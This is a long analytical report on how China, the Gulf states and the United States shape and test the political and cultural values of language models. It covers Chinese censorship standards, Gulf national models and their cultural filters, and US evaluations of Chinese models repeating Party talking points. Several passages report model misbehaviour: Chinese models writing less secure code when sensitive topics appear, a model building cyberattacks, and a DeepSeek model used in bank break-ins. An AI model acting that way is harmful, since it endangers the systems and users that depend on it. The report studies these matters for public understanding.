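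A word such as "harmony" gives developers little guidance, so the prohibitions that follow it matter more. A service must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the country's image, promotes separatism or undermines social stability. Other prohibitions, such as those on obscenity and the promotion of terrorism, would be familiar to regulators elsewhere.

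The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company or university that develops a model and uses it only internally. An engineer who runs an American open-weight model on an office server does not need permission under these rules, but a company that offers the same model to the public as a chatbot does. This suggests that the regulator cares most about how many people a model reaches.

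Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This wording could cover nearly any public chatbot. The developer first assesses its own model, then sends the regulator's provincial office the report, its rules for labelling training examples, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the application, followed by the national regulator. According to Martin, public AI services must complete the security review and register before launch.

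A company that builds an app on someone else's model follows a simpler procedure. If the underlying model has completed the full filing, the company only has to register with the local office and show users the model's name and filing number. The 2024 technical requirements said that a provider building on a third party's foundation model should use one on file with the authorities. In practice, this keeps ChatGPT and Claude out of Chinese apps without a rule that names foreign models. An American company could apply in theory, but its model would have to pass the same political tests as a Chinese one.

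The rules have since gained more legal backing. The amended Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI since 1 January 2026. Zou Xuegeng (2026) explains in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* that the article writes into statute the approach of giving equal weight to development and security, which previously appeared only in departmental regulations such as the Interim Measures. The amended law also raises the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for network operators and 1 million yuan for the individuals responsible. These maximums apply when a failure to protect network security has especially serious consequences, so they are not the penalty for a single wrong answer about history.

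Regulators also act against what people make with AI once a service is running. By early September 2026 a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and taken action against more than 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, but not foreign models.

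### How developers screen text and test answers

The Interim Measures do not explain how to tell whether a model upholds the required values. TC260-003, a technical document issued by the national standards committee TC260 in February 2024, set out procedures with numerical requirements for checking this. A national standard developed from it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The figures below come from the 2024 document.

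| What the developer checks | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training text | A check before and after collection | Reject the source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Training text, checked by people | 4,000 random items | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training text, checked by software | 10 per cent of the whole | At least 98 per cent acceptable |
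| Blocked keywords | 10,000 | Regular updates |
| The model's answers | A bank of 2,000 questions, with 1,000 drawn for a test | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of 500, with 300 drawn | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | A bank of 500, with 300 drawn | At most 5 per cent refused |

The document divides the dangers into 31 kinds. Eight are violations of core socialist values, including separatism, subversion and damage to the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights and unreliability in fields such as medicine. The bank of 2,000 questions must contain at least 50 on each kind of political danger and each kind of discrimination.

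A model that refused every question mentioning China would pass the refusal test but fail the test in the last row of the table, because the question bank for that test must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. Developers therefore have to teach the model acceptable answers to many political questions. Anyone who measures censorship in Chinese models by counting refusals will miss the questions that a model answers with official wording.

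A model can meet the overall pass rate of 90 per cent while failing every question on a sensitive topic. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on separatism, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that got all of these wrong but answered everything else acceptably would still score 97.5 per cent. No sensible company would rely on this, because officials put their own questions to a model before approving it and would probably not forgive a consistent error about Taiwan. The thresholds give developers a minimum, and officials use their own judgement in difficult cases.

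### One question, from training text to product

Suppose a Chinese company is building a chatbot, and a user will later ask it, "Was Tibet an independent country before 1951?" Tibetan exiles generally say it was, at least from 1912. The Chinese government says Tibet has been part of China for centuries.

As the company begins collecting training text, its crawler finds a news site run by Tibetan exiles. Reviewers sample the site, judge that far more than 5 per cent of its pages promote separatism, and discard all of it. If the authorities block the site in China, the company could not have used it anyway, because blocked information may not serve as training text. A large English encyclopedia passes because only a tiny share of its articles deal with such subjects, but keyword filters and classifiers then remove some of those articles. The company may keep foreign text if it mixes that text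 sensibly with domestic text, whereas Russia's first draft would have required purely Russian data.

Some accounts of an independent Tibet probably survive the filters, perhaps in a biography or travel book that never uses a blocked phrase, so the pretrained model may be able to give the exiles' version. In post-training, the company's annotators follow written rules on each of the 31 dangers. They write or reward answers that give the government's position and mark down answers that call Tibet formerly independent. This trains the model to produce the government's version, though traces of the exiles' version may remain in its weights.

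The company then puts the question in its test bank. An evaluator passes an answer that gives the official history and fails one that says yes. The company could put the question in the refusal bank instead, but a request to write a leaflet for Tibetan independence is a clearer fit there. The model should answer questions about the altitude of Lhasa or the date of the Tibetan new year, so a filter that blocks every question containing the word "Tibet" would be too broad.

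After running its own tests, the company files the model with the regulator, which may ask the model about Tibet in several other ways. Once the chatbot is public, software checks each user's message before the model sees it. If an unacceptable answer still gets through, the Interim Measures require the company to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model by further training or other means, and report the matter. The user in our example will most likely receive either the official history or a refusal, and she cannot tell whether the training text, the annotators or a filter produced it.

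A downloaded copy of the model would lack that filter, and only measurement can show how much censorship would remain in it.

### Curated text

Chinese institutions are also producing approved text to replace what screening removes. On 15 September 2026 the Cybersecurity Association of China released the fourth version of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, a 120-gigabyte collection for training models. *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026), a People's Daily article reposted by NetEase, reports that the association produced the corpus with the national internet emergency centre under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Baidu, the speech-technology company iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu took part, according to ITHome's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026). Developers can get the data by registering on the association's website and verifying their identity.

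The official announcement mentions "high-quality, trusted data" and careful processing, but not values. In *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official texts on his blog, interprets the project as a way to remove ideologically suspect material while improving models' Chinese. His interpretation is reasonable, since the body guiding the work also enforces the content rules, but a shortage of good Chinese text would be reason enough for the project. Zhang Xi complained that developers were falling back on machine translations and synthetic text.

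The corpus is small by current standards. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so 120 gigabytes holds at most about 40 billion characters, or perhaps 25 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the whole corpus would make up less than 0.2 per cent of a collection that size. That share could hardly outweigh everything else on a common subject, but it might matter on a rare one, and a developer could increase its influence by repeating the corpus or saving it for the end of training. The ministry believes that 0.01 per cent of bad text has a measurable effect, so by the same reasoning it should expect the corpus to have more influence than this.

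Other projects state their political purpose more openly. *主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会* (People's Daily Online, 2026) covers a June 2026 working meeting of a "mainstream values corpus" alliance. "Mainstream values" is the usual Chinese phrase for values the Party approves. The article calls such corpora the "fuel" of large models and says their safety and quality affect the underlying character of AI's development. Putin's proposal that Russian museums and institutes digitise more material relies on the same reasoning, though China has gone further in organising companies to act on it.

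The Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission issued separate guidance for government offices in October 2025. It asks offices to share models instead of each building its own, to treat them as assistants to officials, and to keep state secrets out of systems not cleared for them. Much of the guidance therefore addresses waste and data risks. The requirement to avoid political errors applies to officials' chatbots as it does to everyone else's.

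### Who keeps foreign chatbots out

The Chinese government blocks ChatGPT's website, and Article 20 of the Interim Measures allows the Cyberspace Administration to have technical measures taken against any foreign service that breaks the rules. People can get around the block by using a virtual private network, which disguises where a connection comes from, or paying a relay service.

American developers also keep Chinese customers out. Neither OpenAI's GPT models nor Anthropic's Claude is officially available to users in mainland China, according to The Star. Even if China unblocked ChatGPT, OpenAI would still have to decide to offer it there. OpenAI cut off access for programmers in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. Both companies cite security and American interests,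 not the protection of Chinese users from American values.

This makes the academics' fear of mass influence through ChatGPT hard to apply to mainland China at present. The 500 million users Chen counts presumably mostly use Chinese models. Those who take the trouble and pay to reach an American one are often programmers, who choose it because it writes better code. When the South China Morning Post reported on the relay warning in June 2026, American models held the top six places in a coding ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Some of these users surely ask political questions too, but people who have bypassed the block are unlikely to get all their political information from official sources.

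Foreign values can still enter China less visibly, through the English text that Chinese developers train on and through American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The screening rules cover training text only when the developer plans a public service, and they hardly apply to privately run models.

In his article, Chen also criticises countries that restrict access to advanced technology in the name of security and build "closed-source ecosystems" around their models. He wants China to obtain foreign technology while the state decides which models the public may use. These positions are compatible, but a government that holds both cannot blame foreign companies alone for the absence of their chatbots.

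## The Gulf states: foreign models as a poor fit with Arab and Islamic culture

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have each paid for national language models, but they criticize foreign models less harshly than Russia or China does. Their officials and developers mostly complain that foreign models write weak Arabic and give answers that suit Western users better than Arab or Muslim users. The three states also work closely with foreign developers. A Chinese company built one of Saudi Arabia's newest models, and in February 2026 OpenAI was preparing a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government.

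### What officials and developers complain about

Weak Arabic is the most common complaint. In its announcement *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size*, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute says that popular AI tools give Arabic replies that "sound grammatical but miss meaning" and that they fail with dialect. People write in Modern Standard Arabic but speak regional dialects, some so different that their speakers cannot understand one another.

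Developers blame the poor fit on the training text. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Qatar's national model, puts Arabic at about 0.5 per cent of web content, against 46 per cent for English, although Arabic has more than 400 million speakers. Putin's 2023 complaint about Russian music and literature relied on the same explanation.

The gap between Gulf and foreign models is smaller than the announcements suggest, at least on exam questions. Abbas and colleagues tested several models on ArabicMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school exams in Arab countries. Fanar got 74.7 per cent right, the UAE's Jais got 79 per cent, and open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and Meta got between 72 and 74 per cent.

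The second complaint is that foreign models fit Arab and Islamic culture poorly. HUMAIN (2025), a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced its chatbot as a product for the Arabic speakers and two billion Muslims "who have been underserved by generative AI". Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026) reports a similar view among officials and experts in Qatar, who think the hard part is no longer acquiring the latest technology but ensuring that it understands the people it serves.

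Dependence on foreign suppliers is another concern. Abbas and colleagues want Qatar to control its own data and to be able to change culturally sensitive parts of its system without needing access to another company's model. In *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, an opinion column in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Haefner (2026) warns that a foreign government could cut companies off from the AI tools they rely on. Haefner was not speaking for the UAE, but the fear is the same one Putin expressed in his remark about a button abroad.

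Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, which develops Fanar, come closest to making a charge about values. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) states that the large collections used in pretraining "implicitly encode Western cultural and ideological biases". The paper describes values reflected in the data and doesn't allege that anyone put the biases there on purpose. Abbas and colleagues count "alignment with national values" among the benefits of owning the whole system. None of these officials or developers accuses a foreign state of using a language model against the Gulf.

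Some of this criticism is advertising, since the organisations making it are often promoting Arabic models. When the UAE launched its first Arabic Falcon model in May 2025, Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the council that oversees the project, mainly expressed pride. According to The New Arab's *UAE unveils new Arabic-language AI model, expands Falcon project*, he was "prouder still" that the Arab world's best-performing model came from the UAE.

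### The national models

Some Gulf developers trained their national models from scratch, while others saved a great deal of money by adapting a foreign model. An adapted model may keep some of the original's values.

| Model | Main backer | Recent version | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon (UAE) | Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council | Falcon-Emirati, October 2026 | The 2025 Arabic version began from the institute's own Falcon3-7B |
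| Jais (UAE) | Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, with Abu Dhabi's Inception | Jais 3, October 2026 | Jais 2 began from scratch |
| ALLaM (Saudi Arabia) | The state data and AI authority, then Humain | ALLaM 34B, August 2025 | The open 7-billion-parameter version began from scratch |
| humain-m3 (Saudi Arabia) | Humain | Research preview, September 2026 | MiniMax-M3, from China |
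| Fanar (Qatar) | The communications ministry | Fanar 2.0, March 2026 | Google's Gemma-3-27B |

Falcon did not originally support Arabic. In *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic*, Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues (2025) explain that they added it by training the model further on text written by Arabic speakers, with no translations, to capture the culture as well as the language. The institute released the larger Falcon-H1-Arabic family in January 2026 (*Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*, 2026). It released three more models in October, including Falcon-Emirati, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presents that model as one that learns "the dialect, the culture, and the nuance".

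Arabic makes up a larger share of Jais's training data than of almost any web collection. *Jais 2* (2026), a report by the university, Inception and the American chip company Cerebras, describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained them on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic and 1.6 trillion tokens of other web text, mathematics and code, so Arabic made up a little over a quarter of the total. The Arabic text includes 17 dialects, poetry and religious texts. In post-training, the developers added examples of Islamic questions and answers, cookery, verse and the interpretation of dreams, which has a long tradition in Islam.

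Jais 3 appeared in October 2026, and *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reports that the Jais platform can transcribe dialects from 19 Arab countries. The UAE's AI university also has ambitions outside Arabic, and in September 2026 it released K2 Horizon, a family of six models. *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) covered the family as a record for openness.

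Saudi Arabia's ALLaM model began at a national AI centre under the state data and AI authority. Humain took it over and in August 2025 launched Humain Chat, which runs on ALLaM 34B. Humain said in its announcement that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the model, and that it has "deep alignment with Islamic, Middle Eastern, and cultural nuance". The announcement includes no example of an aligned answer and no list of topics the chatbot avoids. Humain runs the service on its own machines in Saudi Arabia, which reduces the data risk.

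A year later the Chinese company MiniMax delivered a much larger model, humain-m3, which Humain had commissioned, according to the announcement carried by GDN Online. The model is based on MiniMax-M3, with further pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. It has 428 billion parameters and had the highest average score on seven Arabic tests among the models Humain compared. The use of a Chinese base is public, and *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* (Dou) also describes it. Middle East AI News (2026) reports that Humain plans to release the weights after safety training.

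Qatar has moved from training its own model to adapting a foreign one. *Fanar* (2025), the report on the first version, describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on nearly a trillion tokens. The communications ministry sponsored the work "to enable sovereign AI technology development". For the second version, Abbas and colleagues had 256 Nvidia H100 processors, too few to train a competitive 27-billion-parameter model from scratch, so they continued pretraining Google's Gemma on about 120 billion tokens of selected Arabic and English text and code. Its average on a group of Arabic tests rose from 63.3 to 66.6 per cent, and its English score barely changed.

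Abbas and colleagues call Fanar sovereign because the institute built and runs every part of it without depending on an outside provider. This sovereignty covers Fanar's operation, which Google could not shut down, but not its training, most of which Google did.

### What counts as a culturally wrong answer

Fanar's developers have published far more than the others about the values they want their model to have. In post-training, they began with answers that users had flagged as culturally wrong. For each kind of complaint, they produced an acceptable answer and an unacceptable one, then trained the model to prefer the acceptable one. They got some of the unacceptable answers from models without safety training.

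They also built FanarGuard, a filter that gives each question and answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for fit with Arab culture. Whoever runs the chatbot decides how low a score to tolerate. Abbas and colleagues give examples of answers that are harmless but fit badly:

- A user's parents disapprove of the user's way of life, and the model replies that it is fine to set boundaries or move away from them.
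- A user asks for a Caribbean cake and gets a recipe soaked in rum.
- A user asks whether sex before marriage is permissible, and the model calls it a personal choice if both people consent.

These examples make the complaint much more concrete than most of the speeches do. FanarGuard is designed to detect the preference for individual choice over family duty that keyword filters miss, but its scores are approximate. In Fatehkia and colleagues' test, its cultural score differed from the average human rating by 0.79 points on the five-point scale, about as much as one human rater differed from the other two.

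Fatehkia and colleagues wanted their filter, FanarGuard, to recognise sharp contrasts between Arab and Western views. To make training examples, they told models to answer some questions with respect for Arab and Middle Eastern traditions, including Christian and Jewish ones, and others according to "contemporary Western liberal democratic values", including personal autonomy, freedom of expression and gender equality. Other models then scored the answers for cultural fit. Many Arabs hold those liberal values, and an Egyptian feminist might well prefer the answer that FanarGuard scores lower. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try to model differences within Arab societies.

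Their list of 27 sensitive topics includes polygamy, male guardianship, abortion, apostasy, secularism, blasphemy laws and homosexuality. The filter scores the answer as well as the question, so it does not ban these subjects. The list omits Gulf rulers, elections and migrant workers, which suggests the researchers were mainly concerned with religion and family life. However, Abbas and colleagues later added "political and regional sensitivities" to the material for training Fanar itself.

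A model that misquotes the Quran offends believers regardless of any political bias. Fanar's developers kept Quranic verses out of its training data, but it quoted them anyway. They then trained it to put markers around each verse so that software can check the wording against an approved text. A companion system called Fanar-Sadiq sends religious questions to nine specialised tools, including one that searches more than 51,000 hadith (reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds) and one that calculates inheritance shares under Islamic law.

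### Two tests of cultural fit

Fatehkia and colleagues tested whether the cultural complaint is accurate. They collected questions from Fanar conversations in which users had flagged an answer, took others from an existing Arabic safety test, and wrote some themselves. Three bilingual annotators kept the 1,008 questions where the right answer depended on cultural norms. Five models answered samples of these questions, and three annotators rated 1,448 answers, including 198 written by people.

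About 20 per cent of the answers from Fanar and ALLaM scored below three out of five, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Each model answered about 250 questions, so chance would not usually produce a gap of ten points. Most of the questions came from conversations in which a user had been dissatisfied with Fanar, which probably made the test harder for Fanar.

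The result gives limited support to the claim of a poor fit. The researchers chose questions on which Arab and Western answers differ, so the figures greatly overstate how often a foreign model would offend in ordinary use. The Arab models also failed one time in five. The general-purpose models that did worse included a Chinese one, so the problem is not limited to American companies.

The second test, from Abbas and colleagues, uses newer models and measures knowledge of a culture separately from agreement with its norms. The PalmX score is the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about Islam and Arab culture. The last column gives each model's score for culturally acceptable answers on the institute's own test, in which other AI models judge free-form replies.

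| Model | Knowledge of Islam | Knowledge of Arab culture | Cultural alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-27B | 85.4 | 72.7 | 4.32 |
| ALLaM-7B | 84.6 | 67.5 | 4.10 |
| Jais-2-70B | 89.0 | 75.7 | 3.30 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 82.8 | 72.9 | 3.49 |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 83.4 | 70.7 | 3.34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 86.8 | 74.7 | 3.27 |

Jais scored highest on knowledge of Islam and Arab culture but about the same as Google's and Meta's models on alignment. ALLaM scored lowest on knowledge of Arab culture but second highest on alignment. A government therefore cannot assume that training a model on more Arabic text, or building one from scratch, will make it follow local norms.

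Fanar's first place deserves little weight. Its developers ran this cultural test after every stage of post-training and used the gaps they found to plan the next round, so they were partly training the model to do well on the test. ALLaM's score is better evidence because its developers didn't have that advantage. Jais may simply follow a different idea of good manners from the one Qatar's researchers wrote down.

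### The law and a ChatGPT for the Emirates

Gulf speech laws cover much of what a chatbot might write about religion, rulers and morals, although legislators had human authors in mind. Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 sets a prison term of up to five years for producing or transmitting material that harms public order, religious values or public morals. Its counter-terrorism law of 2017 punishes portraying the king or crown prince as offending against religion or justice. The UAE's cybercrime law of 2021 covers online insults to Islam and material that mocks the state or its founding leaders. Qatar punishes attacks on the emir under its penal code and online violations of "social values" under a 2014 law.

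These laws leave the company that runs a chatbot to work out which answers could break them, whereas China's technical standard tells developers what a model may answer. A cautious company will probably block more than the law requires, because the offences are broad and a model can phrase the same idea in many ways.

OpenAI has had to consider cultural fit in the UAE. In February, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working on a customised version of ChatGPT with the AI group G42. OpenAI officials confirmed to him that they were designing it for the Emirati government to use. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

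Albergotti's unnamed sources described a model tuned to the local dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Albergotti wrote that the parties were still settling the details and that the product "may come with content restrictions", so his report does not establish that OpenAI agreed to promote the monarchy's views.

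Ordinary users in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT. Where Emirati law prohibits content, OpenAI plans to adjust the answers and tell users that a restriction applies. If the model were instead trained to follow the monarchy's line, users would get no such notice, and an American company would be building an enforced position into its product at the request of an Arab government.

OpenAI would make the changes in post-training, because pretraining a separate model for each country would cost too much. The UAE would therefore get a model with mostly American pretraining, later adapted for the country. Qatar got a similar model when it adapted Gemma, but it holds the weights and did the later training itself.

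The project is one of several partnerships between Gulf organisations and foreign technology companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* dates OpenAI's relationship with G42 to October 2023, and CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* records a $1.5 billion investment deal between Microsoft and G42 in April 2024. In Saudi Arabia, Humain and Amazon's cloud business plan to invest more than $5 billion together, and the French developer Mistral has agreed to develop and localise models with Humain. Qatar Foundation has a memorandum with the American company Scale AI that includes joint research on AI ethics and Arabic culture.

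### Why poor fit is a different claim from enemy influence

The Gulf governments can justify an Arabic model without showing that chatbots persuade anybody, or that a foreign government wants them to. If a Muslim user asks for a cake recipe and gets one that contains rum, the model has served her badly even if her views on alcohol don't change. Russia's argument, by contrast, depends on foreign models changing what their users think.

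A supplier can fix a poor cultural fit, which is why Humain could commission a model from MiniMax and the UAE could turn to OpenAI. But a government that suspected a foreign model of hidden loyalty would have little reason to trust the supplier's adjustments, since the hidden behaviour might survive them. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the kingdom as deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing major American partnerships. Saudi leaders may have private worries about both countries, but they evidently don't consider Chinese or American models too dangerous to build on.

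Complaints about cultural fit are milder than claims of ideological loyalty, but they can still lead to political control. Many Arab users plausibly want halal recipes and respect for parents, and Fanar's users asked for some of these things by flagging bad answers. If the UAE did ask for answers that follow the monarchy's line, as Albergotti's source believed, that request served the government, and the case for better Arabic does not support it.

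## The United States and its partners: Chinese models as carriers of Party positions

American officials make a harsher accusation than the Gulf governments do. They say Chinese models repeat the positions of the Chinese Communist Party because Chinese law requires developers to build them that way. China's published content rules support much of this. The US government has also published test scores, which are better evidence than the speeches and single examples that Russian and Chinese officials have offered. In those tests, Chinese models did lean toward Party positions, but less strongly and less consistently than some American analysts describe.

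### The House investigation

In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the House Select Committee on China wrote that DeepSeek's chatbot relies on a model that "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". In April 2026, that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee began investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. In a letter to Airbnb, the chairmen complained that such models "manipulate what they say and suppress what they do not" (quoted in the Washington Examiner, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*).

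The inquiry covered the models' origin, data and training, and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release that announced the results. The committees took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings. Bot Mutiny lists the five findings in their report, "Beijing's AI Playbook":

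- American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but the use is hard to track because nobody who downloads a model needs a contract with its developer. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year.
- Companies choose them for their price, their performance and the freedom to customise them. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
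- Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers in order to copy its abilities. American firms also reportedly sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million of training data a year.
- Beijing promotes open-weight models to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.
- The risks are growing as the models become more capable.

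Only the last finding is about how the models behave, and Bot Mutiny's examples from it concern security. Some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject, and the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks. The most concrete harm in the foreword is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model.

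The chairmen's claim that a model brings in its developers' influence also comes from the foreword. None of the five findings is that a Chinese model has changed any American's views. In terms of the five premises set out earlier, the committees assert that the models lean and that the lean comes from China, then move on to a response. They can do so because they have other reasons to act, such as security. If Chinese models make American software less secure, Congress has grounds to restrict them even if no one asks them about political topics such as Taiwan.

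The chairmen compare Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can alter a downloaded model and sell it inside a product under a new name, and customers may never learn where the model came from.

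A model's Chinese origin can be hidden from the public. Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship coding model, on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which became public only after an independent developer identified the base. It is less certain that the base model's political behaviour survives such adaptation. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that a DeepSeek model answered researchers that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

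### The argument in "Red Lines"

Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, gives the fullest version of the American case about values. He is a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and a former State Department adviser on AI. He warns that the Chinese state can use AI directly, for censorship or propaganda campaigns, and that Chinese models can also carry Party ideology around the world "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

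The second alleged danger is that the models express enforced positions, which would not require a secret plan. Remler attributes the ideology mainly to the data filtering and post-training that Chinese rules require, but accepts that some of the behaviour may be an unplanned side effect of the data.

He also argues that running a Chinese model on servers outside China does not remove the ideology. His example is DeepSeek-V3 on Microsoft's cloud service, where researchers found that its answers still followed Chinese censorship on Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre.

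Remler agrees with Moscow and Beijing that American models carry political values. He writes that systems trained on Western data reflect liberal assumptions about free expression and individual autonomy. Much as Putin might worry about American models, Remler fears that Chinese models will reverse "an era in which American platforms carried liberal defaults", in ways that users may never recognise as ideological.

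Remler distinguishes the cases by the political system behind the models. An American company may lawfully publish a model that criticises the president, whereas a Chinese company cannot release a public chatbot that tells users Tibet used to be independent. This is a strong reason to attribute the Chinese lean to the state and the American one largely to society. The distinction is less useful to a government in Jakarta or Nairobi, for which both leans are foreign. It also does not show how much either lean affects users, and Remler cites no study of users' opinions in this argument.

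Some European governments share the concern. According to Remler, Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about Estonia, which Remler takes as a sign of how many subjects the ideology covers. Estonia is far from China's own territorial disputes, so the distortion might reflect Beijing's friendship with Moscow, but it might equally come from Russian text in the training data. Remler, who gives the finding a single sentence, does not distinguish between these explanations.

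Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence campaigns, funded *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues that examines models including Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K2. The title plays on "information guidance", a Chinese term for steering what the public reads. One heading in the conclusion calls the models "a Trojan horse for Chinese external propaganda", and another warns of easy access to dangerous information. The study thus faults Chinese models for too much control on some subjects and too little on others.

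### How CAISI tests for Party narratives

The best evidence for the American case comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to evaluate advanced Chinese models and assess "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI. *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, published in The Standard, reports that the State and Commerce Departments had been testing Chinese models for ideological bias at about that time, and that one official hoped to publish the results to raise the alarm.

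CAISI asked each model 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Chinese and in English. The subjects ranged from famous ones such as Tiananmen to obscure ones such as China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979. For each question, CAISI had a list of Party talking points that it regarded as inaccurate or misleading. A model's score is the percentage of these talking points that its answers agreed with, averaged across the questions.

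CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the scores. The table's figures are from the September 2025 evaluation. Those for the two R1 models come from Remler, and those for V3.1 come from Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

| DeepSeek model | Released | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
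|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 25.7% | 15.9% |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 12% | 5% |

The models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent. CAISI stated in its summary that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as American ones. A plain average of the six scores in the table is about 11.5 per cent, so the statement is fair as an average, but the scores vary widely. In English, the original R1 repeated fewer Party talking points than the American models did, while R1-0528 in Chinese repeated about ten times as many.

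Remler concludes that ideological alignment is "deepening with every new model". The jump in scores from R1 to R1-0528, released four months later, supports him. But V3.1, released three months after R1-0528, scored less than half as high as that model in Chinese and less than a third as high in English. Remler also cites a second evaluation from December 2025, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored around 25 per cent in Chinese and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B around 14 per cent.

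CAISI expanded the question set for that second evaluation and warned against comparing its scores directly with the earlier ones, but it also ran both R1 models on the new set. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, much the same as R1-0528, and only 7 per cent in English, less than R1-0528. CAISI called the model relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. On these figures, agreement varied with the company, the version and above all the language, and it did not rise steadily.

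The difference between languages matters for the American argument because Airbnb's American guests write to its assistant mostly in English, and Kimi K2 Thinking showed little of the behaviour in English. The behaviour would be worst for people who ask in Chinese, including the many Chinese speakers in Taiwan, Singapore and the United States.

CAISI chose only subjects on which the Party has a position, so a score of 12 per cent does not mean that one in eight answers in ordinary use is propaganda. The score may also miss some censorship, because a count of repeated talking points would not by itself register a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen.

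Another weakness is that CAISI tested only for the Chinese government's positions. It did not write a similar set of 190 questions on subjects such as the 1953 coup in Iran, the case for invading Iraq in 2003 and the prison at Guantánamo Bay, and count how often American models repeated the US government's position. The low scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models therefore show that they rarely repeat the Chinese government's positions, but not whether they repeat those of the US government.

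The agency's political superiors have also used its work to advertise American AI. When it released the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason for other testers to repeat the work, but CAISI's figures don't seem skewed to please him, since they include the English score on which a Chinese model did better than the American ones.

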